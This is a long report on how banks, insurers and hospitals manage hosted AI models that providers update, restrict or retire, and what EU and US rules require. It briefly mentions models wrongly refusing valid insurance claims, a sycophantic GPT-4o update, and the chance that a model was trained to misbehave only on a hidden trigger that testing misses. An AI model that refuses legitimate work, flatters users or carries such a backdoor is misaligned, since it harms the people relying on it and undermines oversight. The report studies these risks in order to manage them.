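Suppose the insurer's model refuses burglary claims that describe an assault. Moving the model to the insurer's own machines ends the refusals if a classifier on the provider's servers causes them, but not if the weights do. An insurer with open weights can then try to train the refusals out, though this may make the model worse at something else. If the insurer has a closed copy, it has to ask the provider, as the CDC did.

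The insurer can find such habits by testing the model before installation. If it runs 3,000 typical claims and finds no wrongful refusals, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate on such claims is below 0.1 percent, because a model with that rate would get through all 3,000 without one only about 5 percent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This works for ordinary refusals, but it can't rule out that someone has trained the model to misbehave only in response to a rare signal that isn't in the tests. Lin saw no basis for suspecting Anthropic of that. Open weights don't remove the doubt either, since nobody can tell from billions of numbers what a model will do in every situation.

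The next version of a model matters less to an insurer than to an army. The Department wants the strongest model available because its opponents will have strong ones too. An insurer could probably assess carpets with the same weights for years. With its own copy, it could also reject a disappointing successor and keep the agent it has, which a customer of a hosted model can't do once the provider retires the old version. But the insurer's copy, like a pinned snapshot, would keep its known faults until the insurer retrained or replaced it.

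Holding a copy also protects the insurer only against actions by the provider. In March 2026, the defense contractors who had built Claude into their products had working software, and Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude. But they had to start removing it from their Pentagon work because the Pentagon, their customer, told them to.

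## Sector rules for banks, insurers and hospitals

Regulators hold banks, insurers and hospitals as responsible for work they outsource as for work their own staff do. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* applies this principle to everything US banks buy from outside. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes it law for financial firms. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, holds a hospital's governing body responsible for services in the hospital even if a contractor provides them.

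A regulator that wants to know why an agent refused a valid claim will ask the insurer, even if a provider's update caused the refusal. Regulatory regimes differ in what they expect the institution to do about such an update and in how much they help it learn that the update happened.

### US banks and the AI exclusion

From 2011, US banks tested their models under SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under it, banks were expected to validate material changes to a model and to have a contingency plan in case a vendor stopped supplying one. Both practices would have been sensible for a hosted language model.

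On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers a statistical model that scores loan applicants. But if an agent first extracts the applicants' incomes from their documents, the guidance doesn't cover that extraction, which is the part a provider's update could make less accurate.

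Comments in the ABA Banking Journal (2026), a trade publication, welcomed the exclusion because it would help banks innovate, especially small ones, and noted that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers now have to sort out the problems of agents on their own. Canada's financial supervisor, by contrast, counts AI and machine learning as models in its Guideline E-23 (2025).

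*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) points out that the exclusion doesn't free American banks from managing the risk. According to the footnote, banks should use their own risk management to decide which controls such tools need. But they are under less pressure to do so than before. Examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. In August the OCC and FDIC also raised the standard for finding a practice unsafe or unsound, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026).

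### Validation when the model keeps changing

The April guidance still describes validation usefully, even for a bank whose agent falls outside it. Validators first examine whether a model's design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. They then compare its outputs with what happened, a step the agencies call outcomes analysis. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors whether performance stays within the range it has set, and adjusts or rebuilds the model if it doesn't.

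The agencies set no fixed interval for repeating validation. The timing depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start using a model earlier if it limits what the model does, watches it more closely and warns the people who rely on it. A forced migration could count as an urgent need. For example, a bank might let the new version of an agent read documents for small loans while its validators finish testing it on large ones.

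Outcomes analysis works poorly for hosted models when the outcomes take a long time to appear. A bank may need two years to learn which borrowers default. Anthropic usually commits to keeping a model for one year, so the bank could have moved its agent to a new model twice before it knew how good the first version's lending decisions were. It would have to rely on quicker evidence, such as whether the agent copied an applicant's income correctly. The insurer has less of a problem because most disputes over a carpet come up within weeks.

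In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap left by the April footnote with a framework for examining generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", following an executive order. It advises examiners to judge an agent by the harm it could do and the power the bank has given it. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

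According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess an agent's risks after a material change and document again what the agent is allowed to do, which systems it can reach and when a person must review its work. The bank may also revisit its privacy analysis when the model or the provider changes, and adapt its validation to models that a supplier updates continuously. The OCC says it isn't creating requirements, but a bank that can show these records to an examiner will have an easier conversation.

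The current guidance on banks' suppliers, from 2023, advises a bank to plan for moving an activity to another supplier or back in-house, and to consider whether a supplier's software might reach the end of its life. In September 2026 the banking agencies proposed shorter guidance that would drop the lists of points to consider in contracts and monitoring. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal would also replace the category of "critical activities", which includes activities that significantly affect customers. Banks would instead concentrate on suppliers whose failure could cause a non-trivial breach of law or material financial harm.

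That could lower the priority of an agent whose mistakes inconvenience many customers but cost the bank little. The agencies are taking comments until 16 December and will keep the 2023 guidance until they finish its replacement, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

### Validating a model nobody can inspect

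A common objection is that a bank can't validate a model when it can't see the weights, the training data or the provider's classifiers. In *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking*, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, calls on banks and their supervisors to work out what happens if an important AI provider changes its model or can't easily be replaced. Regulators have met the same difficulty with older technology from core providers, the companies that run banks' basic account systems. When regulators proposed closer supervision of these companies, they complained that some give banks little transparency (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*).

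Regulators say a bank should test what it can and compensate for the rest. In the April guidance, the Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but says the principles still apply. If validators can't easily check the theory behind a model, they can compare the model with others. Under the 2023 guidance, a bank that can't get information from a supplier should record what is missing and understand the risk. It can then look for other evidence, add controls or choose a different supplier. The September proposal is more lenient and would let a bank decide that other strengths make up for the missing information.

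This answers part of the objection well. The insurer can measure how often its agent decides claims correctly without seeing the model's weights. Even a bank that runs an open-weight model has to validate it mainly by testing it on cases.

Validation is a poor safeguard against silent changes because validators test the whole system as it is on one day, including classifiers and serving software that the provider can alter the next. Suppose a bank had validated a low-effort agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026, before the model stopped reasoning at that setting. Its report would have been accurate when written but out of date by August. Banks therefore need dated notices of changes more than they need the provider's code, but the guidance is addressed to banks and can't oblige a provider to send those notices.

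Banks might have more influence over model providers if they acted together. The FDIC is working with trade groups on an independent body that would set standards and help certify suppliers, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). If that body required advance notice of model changes, a provider would receive one industry-wide demand instead of thousands of separate requests, though each bank would still have to test its own agent.

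### DORA's contracts, registers and exit plans

DORA has applied since January 2025 and, unlike the US guidance, is binding. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and others. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that DORA treats any outside company that provides these firms with software, cloud computing or data analysis as a supplier of information and communications technology (ICT). A company that sells access to a model fits that description, although DORA, unlike the EU AI Act, isn't specifically about AI.

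Firms have to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their ICT systems. An insurer can do this when it rewrites a prompt or moves to a new model snapshot. For changes on the provider's side, it depends on the provider to tell it, and therefore on its contract with the provider.

DORA prescribes much of that contract. The contract must describe the service completely and set termination rights with minimum notice periods. If the service supports a "critical or important" function, the supplier must also accept precise performance targets, audits and inspections, and report anything that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. Such a function is roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, continuity or legal compliance.

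The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic promise far less, so an insurer that classes claims handling as important would need a supplement to them. The supplement needs a target for results on test claims as well as one for uptime. If uptime is the only target, the provider has nothing to report when the agent's decisions change.

Each firm must also keep a register of its ICT contracts and give it to its supervisor. For important functions the register includes subcontractors, so if the insurer buys ready-made claims software, the company that supplies the vendor's model should appear in it. But the standard form records companies and kinds of service, not model versions, so the register would not change if the vendor replaced one Claude model with another.

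For important functions, the insurer needs a documented and tested plan for leaving the supplier without interrupting its business. The contract must provide a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running. A provider that retires a model could argue that this period doesn't apply because the service continues with a newer model. The insurer's claim to a transition period is much stronger if the contract defines the service as a named model snapshot.

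### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

DORA also lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and markets, oversee the most important suppliers directly. They use firms' registers to see which firms depend on which suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists the criteria for selecting these suppliers, including the systemic impact of a large-scale failure at the supplier and the importance of the firms that rely on it.

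On 18 November 2025 the authorities published their first list of 19 critical suppliers. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, all of which sell access to models, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that they expect to bring specialist AI developers under direct oversight.

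Oversight would help most with getting information from suppliers. The authorities can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes to how a supplier manages its risks. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an inquiry, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. For a provider with revenue of €36.5 billion a year, the maximum fine is €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

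EU regulators can't order a provider to keep an old model running. If a provider ignores a recommendation, the last resort is for national supervisors to make financial firms suspend their use of the service, which would stop an insurer's agent in order to put pressure on the provider. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the regulators will have over American providers, even though the list names some of their EU subsidiaries. PwC Legal notes that firms remain fully responsible even for providers that regulators oversee directly.

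The better reason for direct oversight is that many firms depend on the same few providers. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports European Central Bank research which found that shared AI technology can expose firms to common risks even when they use it for different tasks. As a mild example, if 100 banks run agents on a model that is being retired, they all have to migrate in the same weeks, and each bank's plan may assume that consultants and spare capacity will be available. Only someone who sees all 100 registers can notice this overlap.

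### American insurers

US states regulate insurance. Their commissioners agreed on a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half of the states have since adopted it. Unlike the April guidance for banks, the bulletin covers generative AI, and it applies to claims handling, among other uses. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for its AI systems, with controls that match the harm a system could do to consumers. The programme should include testing, retesting and checks for a decline in a model's performance over time.

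The bulletin explicitly says that an insurer buying in a model should investigate the supplier beforehand and, where it can get them, include audit rights and a duty to cooperate with regulators in the contract. The exception for terms it can't get is a realistic concession to small insurers, but an insurer whose supplier refused both would still have to explain the model's decisions. The commissioners can ask for the insurer's testing records and contracts during an investigation, so an insurer that never retested its claims agent after an update would have to disclose that.

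### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is often a medical device, while a hospital agent that books appointments usually isn't. The maker of a medical device normally needs a new decision from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can later make the changes in it without applying again.

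The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, recommends that each plan have three parts. The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. For software that reads patients' notes and warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, one such change might be retraining the model on notes from more hospitals. The *modification protocol* explains how the company will manage its data, retrain the model, test the result and release it to users. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and shows how the protocol controls the risks. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use.

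The company has to set pass marks for the protocol's tests beforehand. It might promise to release an update only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of dangerous combinations the software catches lies entirely above 90 percent. If the new version catches 470 of 500 test cases, or 94 percent, the interval is roughly 92 to 96 percent and the update passes. If it catches 94 of 100, the score is the same, but the lower end of the interval is about 89 percent and the update fails. A company that wants to update quickly therefore has to collect enough test cases long before it needs them.

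If the software runs on another company's hosted model, the maker can write a plan for the parts it controls, such as the prompt and the threshold for showing a warning. The plan could perhaps include a move to a particular successor model that the maker can already test. A plan to adopt whatever the provider releases next would probably fail, because the FDA wants changes specific enough to verify and validate, and the maker can't describe the training data of a model that doesn't exist yet. In a November 2024 paper for an advisory committee, FDA staff also noted that a maker may have little information about another company's foundation model.

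No plan of this kind covers changes the model provider makes without notice, because the device maker has to test an update before patients are exposed to it. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485. Under its purchasing requirements, a maker should, where applicable, get its supplier's written agreement to announce relevant changes before making them. A provider that sells the same service to every customer may refuse, in which case the maker could build on its own fixed copy of an open-weight model.

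Retirement of the model is even more awkward. If the plan doesn't cover the successor and the change needs a new clearance, the maker has to wait for the FDA, which aims to decide most such applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. With 60 days' notice from Anthropic, the old model could disappear a month before the decision, even if the maker applied on the first day. The hospital would have to do without the warnings until then.

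### A retirement notice for the claims agent

The European insurer doesn't need anyone's permission to replace the model behind its claims agent, but it must be able to show how it did so. DORA's technical rules require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or carry it out, so the engineers can't approve their own work. The table gives a plausible schedule for the change if the insurer classes claims handling as an important function and its provider sends notice that the model will be retired. The law sets none of these durations.

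| Step | Who does it | What they record | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the notice | Claims department and IT risk staff | Affected work, deadline, importance of the function | 5 |
| Choose a successor | Engineers, lawyers and buyers | Reasons for the choice, data terms, changes to the contract | 10 |
| Adapt and test the agent | Engineers and claims handlers | Test claims, settings, errors, changes to the prompt | 30 |
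| Check the tests | Risk staff who didn't build the agent | Weaknesses and limits on use | 10 |
| Approve the change | A manager independent of the project | The decision and the fallback plan | 5 |
| Run in parallel, then release in stages | Engineers and claims handlers | Differences between versions, incidents | 14 |
| Total | | | 74 |

DORA requires that the insurer's board be told about planned material changes concerning suppliers and their effect on important functions, but the board doesn't have to approve the new model. If the new model comes from a different company, the insurer also has to inform its supervisor of the planned contract in good time and update its register.

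If the insurer needs 74 days, it would overrun Anthropic's 60-day minimum notice by two weeks. A vendor that took a week to pass on the notice would make that three weeks. OpenAI's usual six months would leave more than three months to spare, but the three months it gave for GPT-4.1 would leave only 18 days. Google's two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon would run out before the insurer had chosen a successor. The 30 days for adapting and testing may also be too few, judging by VentureBeat's October survey.

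The schedule becomes manageable if the insurer chooses, tests and independently checks a successor model before any notice arrives. Only 24 days of work then remain, and the insurer can keep the old model as a fallback for the rest of the 60 days.

An insurer that runs out of time can send the remaining claims to its staff, or use the new model under tighter limits, with a person reviewing every refusal. DORA's technical rules allow a firm to make emergency changes and document and approve them afterwards. An insurer that lost Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June 2026 and switched to Opus 4.8 could have used this provision. Using it would be harder to defend if the provider had announced the model's retirement two months earlier.

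## Rules that bind the model provider

Banks and insurers answer to their regulators for changes that a model provider makes. A law could instead require the provider to tell deployers about a change, assess it, or keep the old version available. The table shows how far the main European and American laws impose these requirements.

| Law | Must the provider tell deployers? | Must anyone assess the change? | Must the old version stay available? |
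|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | It must update its documentation for companies that build on the model, but needn't warn them beforehand | Only for large-scale risks from the most powerful models | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems (from December 2027) | As far as its customer needs the information to comply | Yes, if the change is a "substantial modification" | No |
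| California's SB 53 | It must publish a report when it releases a substantially modified model | Large developers, for catastrophic risks | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Only if silence would mislead customers | No | Only if a broken promise leads to an order |
| EU Data Act | No | No | For a short switching period at most |

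### Documentation for companies that build on a model

The EU AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for AI systems, such as a finished recruitment tool, and another for the general-purpose models inside them. It calls the responsible company a "provider" in both cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 25* defines a provider as a company that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Anthropic is therefore a model provider, and a vendor that sells recruitment software built on Claude is a system provider. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in its work. A bank that builds a loan agent for its own use is both its provider and its deployer.

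Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required model providers to document their models for other companies. The Act's 2026 amendments didn't postpone this duty, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Article 53 of the Act requires providers to give the documentation to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, and to keep it current. The documentation must enable those companies to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. Many open-source models are exempt from this requirement.

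*Annex XII* requires the documentation to include at least the model's release date, the size of its inputs and the applicable usage policy. Anthropic therefore also had to update this documentation when it extended its human review requirement in November 2026. But the annex does not list a retirement date, a classifier's threshold or a default reasoning setting. A hospital that buys finished software has no right to the documentation, because the model provider owes it only to the company that built the software.

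OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that adds some detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories update the documentation for new versions of the same model, keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release, and normally answer further questions from system providers within 14 days. These measures would help a vendor find out afterwards what had changed, but they wouldn't have helped much with Gemini 4 Argon. A vendor that asked about the replacement on the day Google announced it might not have received an answer until the day the rerouting began.

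The Act treats a provider's own updates more lightly than a customer's. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the insurer fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 5,000 old claims of 2,000 tokens each, the training takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, at roughly six operations per parameter per token. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, 500,000 times as much.

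No such threshold applies to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that any change the provider makes after the main pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A provider could make a model far more flattering, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, and have to give its customers only revised documentation.

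Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them for systemic risks and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But systemic risks are harms on the scale of the whole EU market, so an update that makes an agent refuse valid carpet claims wouldn't count as one.

### High-risk systems and the postponed dates

The Act imposes stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include tools that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness, or set prices for life and health insurance. The duties therefore apply to a bank's loan agent but not to the carpet agent, because household claims aren't on the list.

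In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved to 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by member states. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only the standard on quality management and were still working on the rest.

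Systems already in use when the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. If a model provider forces a bank to move its older loan agent to a new model in 2028, the agent could therefore come under the Act for the first time.

Once the rules apply, Article 26 will require a deployer to follow the system's instructions for use, have competent staff oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the system provider and the authorities. These duties could help the deployer notice a harmful update, but they don't require anyone to announce one.

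A deployer can also become the system's provider and take on the heavier duties. Under *Article 25*, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A retailer would probably become a provider if it bought a tool for ranking job applicants and then gave it attendance records to choose employees for promotion. So would a company that connected a general chatbot to CVs and had it produce a shortlist. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider if its staff only ask the chatbot to summarise CVs.

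When a customer turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly stated that customers must not make that change. A sentence in a chatbot's terms could therefore mean that a company that adapts it for a high-risk use has to meet all the duties without the original provider's help.

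### An update under an assessed system

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a vendor's tool that ranks job applicants for a retailer. After assessing the tool, the vendor replaces its general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. A vendor might do this because the model provider is retiring the old version. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, with support from companies including Microsoft, which sells hosted models.

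The vendor has to decide whether the swap is a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the vendor didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either alters the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. If the swap qualifies, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment against those requirements. The vendor of a recruitment tool does this itself, while many medical devices need an outside body to do it. Neither the retailer nor the model provider has to reassess the tool, though the retailer would have to if it had built the tool.

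It isn't clear how large the effect on compliance has to be. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. A new model surely affects who gets a job more than a new operating system does. But the definition requires that compliance "is affected", and a vendor could argue that a more accurate model doesn't affect it.

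Suppose the new model ranks 920 of 1,000 test applicants correctly, up from 900. Among the 100 applicants over 55, it gets 80 right, down from 90. The vendor has to state accuracy for specific groups in its technical documentation, so the fall would be hard to dismiss even though overall accuracy improved.

A vendor can avoid some of this work by planning for new models in its first assessment, much as American device makers do with their change plans. It could commit to the same tests and pass marks for every later model. The Act doesn't specify how detailed such a plan must be. Its express exception for changes determined in advance covers systems that continue to learn after release, and replacing a hosted model isn't learning in that sense. The vendor may still be protected, because the definition covers only changes "not foreseen or planned".

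If the vendor called the model through an alias, the model provider could change the tool without the vendor doing anything. Article 25 makes any "third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider. A literal reading could make OpenAI responsible for a recruitment tool it has never seen. A court would probably reject that reading, since OpenAI changed its own model and not the vendor's system, but the text doesn't rule it out. Article 43 sets no deadline for the new assessment and no rule on whether the tool may keep running in the meantime. A vendor that pins a model snapshot can at least finish the assessment before it switches to a new snapshot.

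Even a clearly permitted change to one system can cause problems in another that relies on it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate how risky an operation is for a patient and a second to warn nurses when patients deteriorate. The second system sets its alarm threshold partly from the first one's score. The first system's maker recalibrates it on newer data, following a plan declared in advance, and the system's estimates for elderly patients improve. The alarms may get worse, because the second system's maker tested it with the old scores. The combination carries a new risk even though nobody has substantially modified either system.

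Small updates can also add up. If a vendor makes six changes that each lower accuracy by half a percentage point, no single change may look substantial, but together they lower it by three points. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though he acknowledges that this would add to the burden on companies.

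Model providers often send randomly chosen users to an unreleased model to compare it with the current one. If a provider did this with the vendor's requests, an assessed tool would rank some applicants with a model that nobody had assessed for that purpose. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing "in real-world conditions". It provides a supervised procedure for testing high-risk systems in those conditions, normally with the consent of the people involved. Schnurr finds no equivalent procedure for general-purpose models.

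He also finds that the Act has few rules on how companies should notify one another of modifications. The closest rule is in Article 25, which requires a system provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the system provider needs to comply. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials provisionally agreed in March to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. The amended article names suppliers of AI models.

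A vendor can't judge whether a change is substantial without knowing about it, so it has a strong argument that the agreement must provide for notice. But the article leaves the length of the notice period to the parties, and a small vendor will struggle to get a long one from OpenAI.

### How the Commission can force a change

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI plans to remove two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from its API before then.

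The Commission can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and fine the model's provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with revenue of €36.5 billion, the maximum fine is about €1.1 billion. That is six times the most that the European financial authorities could charge the same company for refusing to cooperate.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may also ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request may be fined. These powers protect the public, but they could also disrupt deployers. If the Commission asked for stricter safeguards, the provider might put a new classifier in front of a model that customers had pinned. A withdrawal would stop every European agent that depended on the model.

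The article doesn't require the Commission to give deployers notice. The Commission can ask for new safeguards only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, but it can ask for a withdrawal, the more drastic measure, under the looser condition that this is "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, but it doesn't have to. A dialogue could give the provider time to warn its customers, which Anthropic didn't have when the US government ordered it to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026.

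### California, New York and the Federal Trade Commission

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a report on their websites by the time they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people.

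A deployer learns little from the report. The developer may publish it on the day of the release, so the law gives customers no time to test. The law doesn't define "substantially modified". If an update made the carpet agent refuse more valid claims, the report could be complete and accurate without mentioning it. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

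New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow the Californian law closely. Both laws face federal opposition. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so pre-emption would need an act of Congress or a court ruling. If that happened, deployers would lose some public information, but they wouldn't lose any right to advance notice or to keep using an old model, because neither law gives them one.

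The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a much older and broader law against deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. If a provider advertised a snapshot as fixed and then secretly replaced its weights, the FTC would have a good case. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. Unfairness is harder to prove if an update helps most customers, or if customers could have avoided it by pinning a snapshot.

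The closest precedent is a case against the pest control company Orkin, which had promised termite customers a fixed annual fee for as long as they renewed, then raised it on about 207,000 contracts. The FTC found this unfair and ordered Orkin to restore the old fees, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 1988. The FTC could perhaps also order a provider to restore a model that it had promised to keep running. But Orkin had made a clear promise, while providers' terms usually reserve the right to change the service. The FTC also mainly protects consumers and small businesses, and the insurer can't sue under the FTC Act itself.

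### Whether the Data Act reaches hosted models

The EU's Data Act has given customers a right to switch between cloud services since September 2025. It covers services that give customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of "configurable, scalable and elastic" computing resources. A hosted model runs on such a pool, and the Act covers finished software as well as rented machines, so it probably covers model APIs. A provider could argue that its customers buy the model's outputs and don't configure any computing resources. That argument is weaker if customers can reserve capacity or fine-tune the model.

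If the Act applies, the insurer can start a switch with at most two months' notice. The transition then normally lasts up to 30 days, during which the provider must keep the contracted service running with due care. From 12 January 2027 the provider may not charge for the switch. The insurer must still pay its own costs, such as the €40,000 it would spend on moving its agent in the earlier example.

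The provider also has to hand over the insurer's data, including data generated by the insurer's use of the service. This clearly covers stored conversations, but it may not cover the model's encrypted reasoning, because the provider can withhold trade secrets as long as this doesn't impede the switch. The weights of a fine-tuned model are harder to classify because they combine the insurer's examples with the provider's model.

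The transition period comes closer than anything else in these laws to keeping an old model available. But it starts only when the customer decides to leave, and the contract may define the service as access to whichever models the provider currently offers.

### The case for a duty to give notice

In a companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) argues that suppliers should volunteer information that the recipient may not know exists. An update is an obvious case, because a vendor can't ask about a change it hasn't noticed.

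The provider would have to stay in contact with every company that builds on its model, and those companies would have to read its notices. If a notice takes 15 minutes to read and goes to 1,000 companies, they spend 250 hours in total reading it. Suppose a company affected by an unexplained change would spend 50 hours searching for the fault. The notice is then worthwhile if it spares more than 5 companies that search. A notice about a change of weights would easily meet that threshold, but one about routine server maintenance might not. A sensible law would therefore limit the duty to notify to changes that the provider expects to alter answers, refusals or accepted settings, or that its own tests show will do so. But that limit might have excluded the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

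Schnurr proposes that information pass along the existing chain of contracts, from the model provider to the cloud platform, then to the vendor. This is practical because a model provider often doesn't know which companies use its model through a platform. But each company that passes on a notice leaves the deployer less time to act on it.

The main objection to advance notice is that it would slow safety fixes, such as OpenAI's quick replacement of that update. Describing a new classifier in advance could also help attackers prepare for it. An exemption for urgent fixes largely addresses these objections, though a provider could call almost any change urgent.

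Schnurr warns that model providers may refuse to serve high-risk uses if they find the duties excessive or unclear, and that this would be especially harmful in fields such as medicine, where AI could be very valuable. A broad definition of substantial modification could also lead vendors to keep an inferior model for years to avoid another assessment.

### The case for a minimum support period

A minimum support period would protect deployers more than advance notice of a change, because notice doesn't help a hospital that can't finish testing in time. The EU already has a similar rule in the Cyber Resilience Act. From December 2027, it will generally require makers of connected products to provide security updates for at least five years. But this means makers must keep changing the product, while deployers of AI agents want the model to stay the same.

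The cost of running old models would burden small companies most. Suppose a law required providers to keep each model for a year after its successor appeared. A provider that released a new model every three months would always have four old ones in service. At the earlier estimate of €420,480 a year for the 16 chips that a large model needs, the four would cost about €1.7 million a year. That is 0.005 percent of revenue for the provider that earns €36.5 billion, but about a third of revenue for a start-up that earns €5 million.

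A law could exempt small companies, as SB 53 does for some of its duties. Their customers would not be protected, though many small providers publish open weights that a customer can keep. Large providers might respond to the law by releasing fewer models or charging more for old ones. Charging more seems fair, since the deployers that need an old model would pay for the chips it occupies.

The evidence supports a duty to give notice more clearly than a duty to provide a long support period. Giving notice is a small burden for a provider, and several already do it voluntarily before they retire a model. A guaranteed period of six months would match what OpenAI usually promises and would have covered the 74 days the insurer needed to migrate. Both duties would need an exception for cases where the Commission asks for a model's withdrawal, so deployers would still need a tested fallback.
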